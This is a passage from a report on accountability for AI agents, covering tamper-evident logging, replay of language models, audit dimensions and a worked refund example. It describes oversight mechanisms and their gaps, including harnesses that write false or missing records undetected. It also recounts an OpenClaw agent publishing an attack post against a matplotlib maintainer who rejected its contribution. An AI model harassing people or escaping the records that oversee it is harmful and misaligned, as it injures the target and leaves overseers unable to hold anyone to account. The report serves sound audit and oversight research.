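Suppose an employee later changes "none" to "payments manager" in entry 3. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash gets, say, 6b72, but entry 4 still contains e05b, so the chain is broken. The employee can repair it by writing 6b72 into entry 4, but this changes the final hash from 91d4 to perhaps c3f8. The four entries are then consistent again, and only a person who wrote down 91d4 beforehand can tell that the log was altered.

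A digital signature lets the retailer give outsiders that final hash in a form it cannot later deny. The retailer signs a message with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the retailer's public key. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key. At 14:03 the retailer signs a statement that its log has reached 91d4 and sends it to the carrier. If the retailer later produces a log that ends in c3f8, the carrier can prove that the retailer changed its records, even though the carrier never saw the entries.

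To check that entry 3 belongs to the log, however, the carrier has to follow the chain from there to the end. A Merkle tree shortens this check by combining hashes in pairs:

```
a = H(entry 1)    b = H(entry 2)    c = H(entry 3)    d = H(entry 4)
ab = H(a, b)      cd = H(c, d)
root = H(ab, cd)
```

The retailer signs the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, it gives the carrier the entry, d and ab. The carrier calculates c from the entry, then cd, then the root, and compares it with the signed root. An edited entry 3 would produce a different root. The carrier learns nothing about the other three entries, which may concern other customers.

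Each time the log doubles in length, this proof grows by one hash. The proof for a log of 1,000,000 entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, while a plain chain may need a million hashes, or 32 megabytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events, made by replaying four million real events from their department's servers 20 times. A proof for a random event took about 3 kilobytes. The same proof in a hash chain would have taken 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. One processor core could record 1,750 events a second, with 83 per cent of its time spent on signatures. It could have recorded 10,500 a second if the signing were done elsewhere. The system produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent events but 32 a second for events from anywhere in the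 log, because it had to fetch old entries from disk.

Their log can also prove that a later version extends an earlier one. Without this proof, the retailer could sign one history for the carrier and a different one for the developer, and each would look valid on its own. The carrier and the developer still have to compare the signed roots they receive. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident. They also assume that at least one auditor is honest, but the refund case has no auditor yet.

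This approach already works on a large scale for websites. Browsers use certificates to tell a genuine site from an impostor, and Certificate Transparency records their issuance in public Merkle-tree logs. *Right to History* (2026), which reports that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates, proposes similar logs for agents' actions.

### PeerReview

A tamper-evident log preserves what a computer recorded, but someone still has to decide whether the recorded conduct was acceptable. PeerReview provides the log and also makes that judgment. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives. When the carrier's node sends its collection report, it attaches a signed hash that covers its log up to that message. The retailer's node logs the report and acknowledges it with its own signed hash. Each company now holds proof of what the other logged,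 so neither can later change the order number undetected. The retailer cannot invent a report either, because its log entry has to contain the carrier's signature.

A dishonest node might keep two logs and show a different one to each partner. To prevent this, each node forwards the signed hashes it receives from a partner to that partner's witnesses, other nodes assigned to check it. The witnesses ask for the partner's log and test whether all those hashes fit into a single chain. They then start a fresh copy of the program the partner is supposed to run, feed it the recorded inputs, and compare its outputs with those in the log. If the outputs differ, the log and the signed hash together prove the fault to any other node. The program serves as the standard, so nobody has to write down rules of good conduct.

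A node may also refuse to answer its witnesses. Because the witnesses can't tell a refusal from a slow network, they can only suspect the node until it answers. Other nodes can refuse to deal with it during that time.

According to Haeberlen and colleagues, this guarantees that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty node involved. That faulty node may be an accomplice, meaning one that sent messages resulting from the original bad message, rather than the node that first broke the protocol. Correct nodes also end up permanently suspecting any node that never acknowledges a message from a correct node. No correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

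These guarantees hold only if messages eventually arrive, each node has a key tied to its identity, and every group made up of a node and its witnesses has at least one honest member. The program must also be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

In one test, three nodes of an email network tried to suppress a stored item by denying that it existed, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. With five witnesses checking each node, network traffic in the email system rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second. A file server with two witnesses could handle only about a third as many requests, although it did much better when it postponed the checks until quiet periods. By extrapolation, the strict guarantees would limit the email network to about 130 nodes, but it could grow beyond 10,000 if its users accepted a tiny chance of missing a fault.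 Witnesses also have to be willing to do the checks. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) later presented an accountability protocol for networks with selfish nodes.

Haeberlen and colleagues do not recommend relying on accountability alone where a fault causes serious and irreversible harm. Their examples include a cash machine paying out money, and a misdirected refund of $1,900 is a similar case.

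### Replaying a language model

Witnesses could easily replay a conventional refund program, but the support agent runs on a language model, which normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Randomness alone would not be a serious obstacle, because a computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. PeerReview already records seeds so that witnesses can repeat the same choices.

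However, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the randomness switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of one large model produced 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects that order. The support agent's reply to one customer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

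Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) introduced calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It reports that all 1,000 runs with these routines gave the same output, though the routines were somewhat slower. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) uses the same kind of repeatability to reduce the computation needed for checking. Several validators each regenerate one part of an answer, and they catch a false passage if one of them happens to pick it. But both sides need the same software and type of processor, which companies that distrust each other may not have.

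Karvonen and colleagues instead tolerate small differences. The company running the model and the party checking it agree on a seed. The checker runs the recorded answer through its own copy of the model to see which token the copy would have chosen at each point. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where they differed, the checker measured how close its copy had come to choosing the recorded token, then averaged over many tokens to allow for rounding. Within 300 tokens, this distinguished the agreed model almost perfectly from a compressed, cheaper version. A slight change in the randomness setting was harder to spot when the two sides used different processors. A mathematical proof that the computation was correct would need no such tolerance, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token, even for a small model.

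*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids part of the problem by recording the model's output and treating it as an input. A witness can then exactly re-run the ordinary software around the model. In the refund case, this could show that the payment system received a request for $1,900 and had no limit to apply, but not why the model made the request.

Even an exact replay of the model would reveal less than replay does in PeerReview, where any departure from the reference program is a fault. A language model that misreads an instruction will misread it again in an exact replay. If the developer's update made the support agent more likely to ignore the $200 limit, a witness running the same update would reproduce the payment and find no discrepancy. Haeberlen and colleagues had already warned that their method enforces the letter of a protocol and not its spirit, and the gap between the two is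 much wider with language models. Replay could still settle a dispute over which version of the model ran and what instructions it had. But the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, so a retailer whose agent uses a model its maker keeps private would have to ask someone else to check.

### Audit trails for agents

Tamper-evident logging transfers to agents more easily than replay, since it makes no difference to a hash how an agent reached its decision. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, log each action in a hash chain and combine every 100 entries in a Merkle tree. They publish a 32-byte hash for each batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single company controls. Publishing the hash somewhere the operator cannot change it is called anchoring. They then tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events in ten places and counted how often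 each layer of protection caught it:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The plain chain missed changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. Two versions of a log can each be internally consistent, so detecting a substituted version requires a fixed reference outside the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes another hash-chained log of agents' decisions, also acknowledges that only an external anchor can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the entire table. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) concludes more generally that a log kept within the operator's own domain still requires everyone to trust the operator.

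A timestamping service or a shared public log could serve as the anchor instead of a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that these may be simpler for companies that can agree on one in advance, but they did not test their system against them. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events, once every 100 events, costs $2.30. If the agent performs one action a second, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before it is anchored. Anchoring every ten events shortens this to ten seconds and raises the cost to about $23.

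Recording an action took about 48 microseconds, too short a delay for anyone to notice in a refund. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it runs. The delay is therefore hardly a reason to do without such records. Yet the team, which grades records on four levels from unprotected to signed, found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

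Draft standards may change this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, that would require agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. International and European standards on logging by AI systems are also nearly finished. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it does not require those logs to be cryptographically protected.

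### Missing and false entries

A log can be unaltered and still be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories, adapted here to the retailer. In one, the support agent makes two refunds in March, both with approval, and logs both. In the other, it also makes a third refund without approval and logs only the first two. The logs are identical, and every hash and signature in them is valid, so no test that uses only the agent's log can establish that every refund had approval.

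Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a harness, the software that passes messages between a language model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the harness, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it can detect only changes made after a record is written, and nobody had changed these records.

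Omissions also happen without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. The defective records looked as orderly as the rest. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

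Their remedy is a second record with a different author. They kept a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model, then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two records. On runs with a model they had not used before, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. PeerReview protects against omissions in a similar way, because the other party to each message holds a signed acknowledgement. The retailer's bank is the obvious second author. If the support agent left the $1,900 payment out of its log, the bank statement would still show it. But the bank has no record of which order number the agent had seen, or of actions that don't involve the bank, such as a misleading message to the customer.

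Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee the integrity of events that reach their recorder but do not try to ensure that every event does. For future work, they suggest running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make it harder, though not impossible, to keep an action out of the log.

An entry may also be false from the start. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log is intact and its program runs correctly, but the input is wrong. Similarly, if the carrier's agent reported the wrong order number, the carrier's signature would be valid and both companies' logs would match. Only something outside the logs, such as the customer's collection receipt, could reveal the error. The signature would still prove that the carrier had made the claim, which is what the retailer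 needs to hold the carrier to it.

### Storage and privacy

These records need a modest amount of storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues use 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for an ordinary log, so 100,000 actions take up about 51 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach's tree added 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log. Each node in PeerReview's email network produced 14.4 megabytes of log an hour, or roughly 125 gigabytes a year.

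Privacy is a harder problem, because the refund log may contain two customers' names, an address and payment details, and witnesses or auditors at other companies may need to read it. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving any part of a system that handles sensitive information out of PeerReview, but that part then goes unchecked. For the retailer, that would include most of what the support agent does.

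Encryption allows narrower access. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool, into the chain and encrypt the full content of each event under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The protection depends on the retailer cooperating with the auditor, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

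Customers may also have a legal right to have their data erased, as they do under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but removing an entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* makes the encrypted content unrecoverable and leaves the hashes in place, so the chain can still be verified and the record of each decision and its outcome survives. With Crosby and Wallach's method, a log's operator can delete whole groups of entries and prove that it removed nothing it had agreed to keep. In one test, they kept only the events from a single server, about 2 per cent of the total, and the log shrank to about 2 per cent of its original size.

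It is less clear whether this counts as erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no legal claim for their version, since the answer depends partly on whether someone could still link the remaining details to a person. Computer scientists also disagree on how to define erasure. In a talk that Könighofer and colleagues summarise, Aloni Cohen distinguished definitions that aim to keep the data confidential from those meant to give people control over it.

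Erasure also removes evidence. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least, because a fault may go undetected if the evidence for it surfaces after the log is gone. If the retailer erased each refund's details after 30 days and the customer complained on day 40, the retailer could still prove that its agent had made a payment, but the log might no longer show who received the money.

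## What a record must contain for an auditor to reach a verdict

A log can list every action an agent took, in a form nobody can alter without detection, and still lack a detail needed to settle a dispute. The retailer has to choose what to record before it knows which customers will complain, or about what.

### From the machine to the people behind it

The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself soon after its launch in June 1996. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes how a subroutine crashed 37 seconds into the flight because it tried to fit a number into too small a format. The backup and active copies of the software were running the same calculation, so both failed. The guidance software then received false data and steered the rocket off course. The subroutine was meant to keep the rocket balanced on the ground and had no purpose after lift-off, but engineers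 had left it running in case the launch was briefly delayed.

Investigators could explain the mechanical failure step by step, but they could not tell from that explanation who should answer for it. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could all have exposed the fault, but each group had concentrated on its own part of the project. The inquiry board spread responsibility across these groups, and nobody held any individual or team directly responsible for the loss of about $370 million.

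In a later paper, *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll therefore calls for records that also show the human decisions behind a system and connect them to the goals of those who govern it. For the misdirected refund, a mechanical record would show a payment at 14:02. A traceable system would also show who at the developer released the latest update, and whether anyone at the retailer had decided to leave the $200 limit out of the payment system. Kroll drew these requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found that the available tools do not yet meet all of them.

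Standards bodies are similarly ambitious. One international definition, which Azarang quotes, concerns how far each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". Ariane's subroutine would have failed that test after liftoff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wants people to be able to trace a security-relevant action to the party on whose behalf it happened. Azarang takes these definitions literally, but finds no instrument behind software teams' records for judging whether a step meets them.

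Agents create more to record. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls behind each action as things to record, so that an investigator can find the step at which a problem entered. Taken literally, this could mean recording almost everything. Kroll suggests that designers should first decide what oversight a system needs and then keep the records required for it. Nobody expects a government office to explain its officials' decisions in terms of their neurons, because reasons at a more useful level are enough.

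### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues apply this approach to agents by starting from the auditor's conclusion. They use "accountability" for the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of doing it. They write the auditor's verdict as:

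`V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)`

Each of the five parts depends on a different quality of the record, which they call a dimension.

| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Auditor's question | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | What happened? | The support agent sent $1,900 to a particular account |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | What else happened during the run? | Whether this was a first attempt, and whether the agent had asked for approval |
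| ν, the finding | Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rule? | Whether the payment broke the $200 limit |
| r, the responsible chain | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The support agent, acting for the retailer |
| σ, the guarantee | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Whether anyone could have edited the log |

Context can change the meaning of an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, and that the agent rewrote it and got a person's approval. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or tried to get round it. Kroll describes a similar problem, in which the operator of a software lottery could run a correct program millions of times and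 announce the run that picked a friend. The record of that run would look perfect, so an auditor could detect the fraud only from a record of the discarded runs.

For evidence integrity, Nian and colleagues define four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry undetected.
- **Level 1:** the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
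- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** the operator also signs entries or batches.

A signature protects a record only after it is signed, so signing an old log does not show that the log was accurate. The scale also has no level for anchoring, and without anchoring a retailer could rewrite a level 3 log and sign it again.

Nian and colleagues consider all five dimensions necessary because each can fail while the others hold. They consider a sixth unnecessary. They treat timeliness, for example, as part of policy checkability, and privacy as a limit on how people may collect evidence rather than a part of auditability. They have no formal proof that the list is complete, and accept that robots or systems with real-time safety limits might require more dimensions.

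### Scoring the refund log

Nian and colleagues also define measures for each dimension. Suppose, for example, that the support agent asked the payments manager for approval through the office chat, got no reply and paid anyway. The retailer's log keeps full payment details for the accountants, but only the time and type of other actions. It contains nothing from the chat.

An investigator would want to know when each action happened, what type of action it was, what the software sent and what it received back. The chain of responsibility runs from the software that acted to the company it acted for. The log identifies the sender of the collection report by a software ID but does not name the carrier.

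| Time | What happened | Phase | Details in the log | Links in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | Carrier's agent reports a collection | Checking | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 14:01 | Support agent looks up the order | Checking | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 14:01 | Support agent asks for approval | Approval | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 14:02 | Support agent pays $1,900 | Payment | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 14:03 | Support agent closes the return | Closing | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

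The scores are then:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage: share of relevant actions that appear at all | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Record fidelity: average share of details kept for those actions | (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 | 62.5% |
| Phase coverage: share of phases that appear | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Gap burden: size of the missing phases | 1 step | 1 |
| Attribution completeness: share of actions with the whole chain | 3 / 5 | 60% |
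| Chain depth: average number of links recovered | (1 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 5 | 1.4 |
| Integrity strength: an ordinary, editable database | | Level 0 |

The measures come in pairs because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. If the agent had asked for approval 40 times in a row, phase coverage would still be 75 per cent, but the gap burden would rise from 1 step to 40. Similarly, a log that covers every action is almost useless if each entry shows only that the agent called some tool.

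The log has an action coverage of 80 per cent, but it omits two details that matter a great deal to the customer, the order number in the carrier's report and the result of the support agent's search. Without them, an auditor cannot tell whether the carrier's agent sent the wrong number or the support agent picked the wrong order.

### A rule that the log cannot settle

The retailer might want to check the payment against four rules:

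1. No refund may exceed $2,000.
2. The agent may pay refunds only between 08:00 and 20:00.
3. A refund must go to the account that paid for the order.
4. A refund above $200 needs an employee's approval.

The log shows that the payment complied with the first two rules. An auditor cannot check the third, because the log does not show which account paid for the order, or the fourth, because the log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues call such rules undecidable from the record, an outcome they keep separate from compliance and violation. Two of the four rules are decidable here, so the log scores 50 per cent on their measure of policy decidability.

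They also prove a general proposition: if a rule needs a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable. The proof takes the fields the rule needs and compares them with all the fields an auditor could collect from those entries:

```
The rule needs:    amount, approval
The log contains:  time, type, amount, account, bank's confirmation
```

An auditor can reach a decision only if every item in the first line also appears in the second. "Approval" does not, so the auditor cannot decide. Logging more large refunds in the same format would not help, because the records would still not show whether anyone had approved them.

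Nian and colleagues admit that this proposition is "not a deep result", and it needs some care in use. A refund of $150 obeys the fourth rule whether or not anyone approved it, so an auditor can reach a verdict from the amount alone. The auditor needs the approval field only for refunds above $200, but those are the refunds the rule exists to control.

An empty approval field might mean that nobody approved the refund or that nobody filled in the form, so the log should explicitly record "none" when there was no approval. The same ambiguity affects whole phases of a run. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but regard the measurement problem as open. Late entries also delay detection. If the retailer wrote approvals into the log only at midnight, an auditor could not detect the 14:02 breach until then, 9 hours and 58 minutes later.

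The paper's formal definition counts a run as auditable if its scores meet thresholds chosen for the particular deployment, but the paper does not explain how to choose them. A retailer that set the threshold for decidable rules at 50 per cent would pass that part of the test, even though an auditor could not tell from its log whether the payment needed approval and had it. The paper's description of accountability is more demanding, since it requires a finding on every relevant rule.

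The method also covers only rules that a program can check. It can check "get approval above $200" but not "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because somebody has to judge what could identify her. Kroll points out that oversight bodies often work without precise rules written in advance, and develop them by judging particular cases. Recording only what today's rules require is therefore risky. After the sofa incident, the retailer might decide that its agent should always compare the carrier's report with the customer's receipt. If the old logs contain no receipts, nobody can use them to find out how often the agent had made the same mistake before.

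### Evidence from code, firewalls and missing logs

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot get all the necessary evidence at any single stage. Before deployment, people can inspect an agent's code but not its conduct. During a run, software can intercept and record actions. Afterwards, an auditor can piece together whatever evidence survives, but cannot restore a field that left no trace. The team presents results for each stage, all from its own tools.

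For the first stage, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, and reported 617 security findings. It classed 269 as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent of the findings involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The team adds that general-purpose scanners missed every flaw in configurations of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

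Nian and colleagues use these security flaws as a proxy for poor auditability because, they argue, an insecure system cannot produce trustworthy records. This is plausible for an agent that an attacker has taken over, but a tool can accept dangerous input and still log every call correctly. Raw counts can also overstate the number of flaws. In a separate scan of OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

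Aegis is a firewall between a language model and its tools. It searches each tool call for signs of danger, applies the deployer's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In a curated test it blocked all 48 attacks, and it wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99 per cent of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

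The test included only 48 attacks, and the team selected them. Even if they had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 per cent. At the same false-alarm rate as in the test, a retailer whose agents made 10,000 harmless calls a day would face 120 needless interruptions daily.

A request to pay $1,900 into a valid bank account doesn't look like an attack, so Aegis would stop the misdirected refund only if the retailer had given it a rule about large payments. With such a rule, Aegis would hold the payment and record the manager's decision, which would supply the missing approval field. Attribution would still be incomplete, because Aegis's records identify the session and the software that made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

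The third set of results concerns text whose logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, and an auditor with the right key can later use it to estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. On a separate measure, with all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy was 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, which is a weak basis for blaming anyone, although other methods reached at most 4.2 per cent.

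The signal must also be in the text from the start, so whoever runs the agents has to cooperate. An auditor cannot use it to check whether agents followed the rules or to repair a doctored record. In the refund case, it might help show which agent wrote a confusing message about the order. But a payment instruction contains little more than an amount and an account number, so there would be hardly any wording to analyse.

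Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of one deployed system, with known violations and all five dimensions measured together. Their evidence also comes entirely from open-source projects, and companies may keep better or worse records that outsiders never see. The results support the claim that protected records can be produced with little overhead, but they provide much less evidence about whether an auditor using those records would reach the right verdict.

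None of the existing approaches in the team's survey covered all five dimensions, so each leaves out something the auditor needs. Tools for monitoring agents recorded prompts, tool calls and other steps, but did not establish who was responsible or protect the evidence. One proposal for signed delegation tokens covers the moment when a person authorises an agent but not what the agent does afterwards. A different proposal keeps hash-chained records of a model's training and deployment, but not of an agent's retries, tool calls or requests for approval.

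The team therefore proposes an "Auditability Card" to accompany agent systems. It describes which actions and phases a system records, which rules an auditor can check, how far back the chain of responsibility goes, what protects the records, and what happens if they go missing. The sample card for Aegis lists that Aegis has no built-in way to recover missing logs. The retailer could have learned from a card like this that its log had no place for approvals, if somebody had compared the card with the retailer's rules.

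### Recording the grounds for an action

An auditor who can fill in all five parts of the verdict may still not know why the support agent thought the payment was due. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record of the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. The record states what the agent claimed, what kind of reasoning the claim required and what evidence supported it. It also lists the tests applied to the claim, any that failed, the evidence still missing and the resulting verdict.

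Under the proposal, an agent may not make a lasting change, such as saving a memory, proceeding with a plan or updating an obligation, until a record exists and contains a verdict. Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue. A predictive model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, although its own scores show little support for the prediction. The system records a decision to postpone the plan and request a drone observation. When the new evidence arrives, the system adds a revised claim without deleting the old one, and approves a different route.

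For the sofa, the claim would be that a particular customer is owed $1,900, and the evidence would be the carrier's report. The record would list an employee's approval as missing, so the verdict would be to wait. Unlike a conventional log, this record can stop the payment if a reason is missing. It also comes closer to what Azarang calls justifiability, since the evidence must be present before the agent acts.

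Chang and Chang have not tested whether the scheme improves decisions. They use the flood as an illustration and leave an experiment to future work. Their scores measure compliance with a stated policy, not the quality of the reasoning. The part of the system that writes the record could also list respectable reasons that had no influence on the decision.

### Answering without a trace

Nian and colleagues claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Chopra and Singh maintain that traceability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability". They repeat the point in a later article, where they criticise Haeberlen for considering only the traceability of actions.

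The paper supports this with everyday cases. A patient whose records leak can hold the hospital accountable without knowing which nurse was responsible. A customer can hold a network provider accountable for a lost connection even if an outside attacker or a broken machine caused it. If Alice avoids detection by getting Bob to act for her, she remains accountable for what she arranged. Avoiding detection may protect her, but it may also bring a heavier penalty for bad faith.

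The two pairs of terms do not quite match. Chopra and Singh use "traceability" for the ability to tell who performed an action, which is narrower than auditability. They use "accountability" for one party's standing to call another to account, whereas Nian and colleagues use it for an auditor's ability to reach a finding. Two variations on the refund case show that the disagreement is also substantive.

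Suppose a fire destroys all the retailer's logs the day after the mistaken payment. The customer still has her collection receipt, and after five days her bank statement shows that no refund has arrived. Together they establish that the retailer broke its promise. The retailer still has to answer to her, even if it can honestly say only that it does not know what its agent did, and she can reasonably judge that explanation inadequate.

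Chopra and Singh are therefore right about promises whose results the account-taker can see. Under their position, a company also can't escape accountability by keeping no records, as it could if accountability required a trace.

The fire affects the retailer's dealings with the developer differently. Suppose the developer had accepted the $200 limit in its contract. The bank can confirm the payment, but it has no record of whether an employee approved it. Without the logs, the retailer would have to rely on its managers' memories to show that the developer broke the agreement. Nian and colleagues have the stronger case here, because Chopra and Singh's own condition, that both parties can observe what is owed, will often require a record when a duty concerns how an agent acts and not just what the customer receives.

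In the second variation, the logs survive and are excellent. They prove that an update from the developer caused the agent to ignore the limit, so an auditor can fill in every part of the verdict. But the developer makes no promises about the agent's behaviour in its contract with the retailer, and it has no contract with the customer. Kroll notes that software vendors often disclaim liability in this way. Unless the law gives somebody a right to an explanation, nobody has standing to demand one from the developer, though the retailer must still answer to the customer.

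Even an account-taker with standing may do nothing. Kroll observes that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or fail to act on them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew about the hazards before disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic factors kept anyone from acting on them.

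A designer can use both approaches. The developer's promise to the retailer, written in Chopra and Singh's notation, mentions an approval and an amount, so the log needs a field for each. Going through every promise this way would show the retailer which facts it must record.

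## The view that every agent needs an identified person behind it

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh had a public record of what an agent had done to him, but he did not know whose agent it was. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. As Willison (2026) recounts, an account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a minor performance improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims that he disputed. This is the incident in which Nguyen and colleagues found plenty of evidence of what the agent did but no one who could be held accountable for it.

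Shambaugh proposes making every agent traceable to its operator, the person who set it running. He contrasts the attack with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, whose reporter used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to him. AI produced false statements in both cases, but only the article had a publisher with a reputation to lose. The site admitted the error and retracted the article, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame.

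### What the activity records showed

Shambaugh examines the agent's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *Forensics and More Fallout*, part of his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. He considers this pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The evidence is weaker for the attack itself, which took only an hour or two, because somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time, as he says in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

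The operator then contacted Shambaugh anonymously. He reports in *The Operator Came Forward* that they described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually told it to reply without checking with the operator. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

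The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an invitation to edit the file and the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that instruction had appeared, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote it.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person was posing as an agent. The public records covered only GitHub, so they could not show which of these had happened. The operator's messages to the agent might have shown it, but only the operator could produce them, and an anonymous operator could have made them up. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

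In Schillemans's terms, Shambaugh got the information phase of accountability without the other two. He could not make the operator answer further questions, and nobody could impose consequences on the operator. The contact still had some value. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) was an early proposal to give each agent a unique identifier linking its actions to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that such an ID could contain an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any other useful facts. The suggested attributes include a description of the system, a list of its known incidents, and links to any agents that created it or that it created.

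The ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. A hash of the model would not identify the instance because agents from the same release share that hash, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. If a malicious message hijacked the retailer's support agent in one conversation, an investigator would need to distinguish that instance from thousands of others running the same software.

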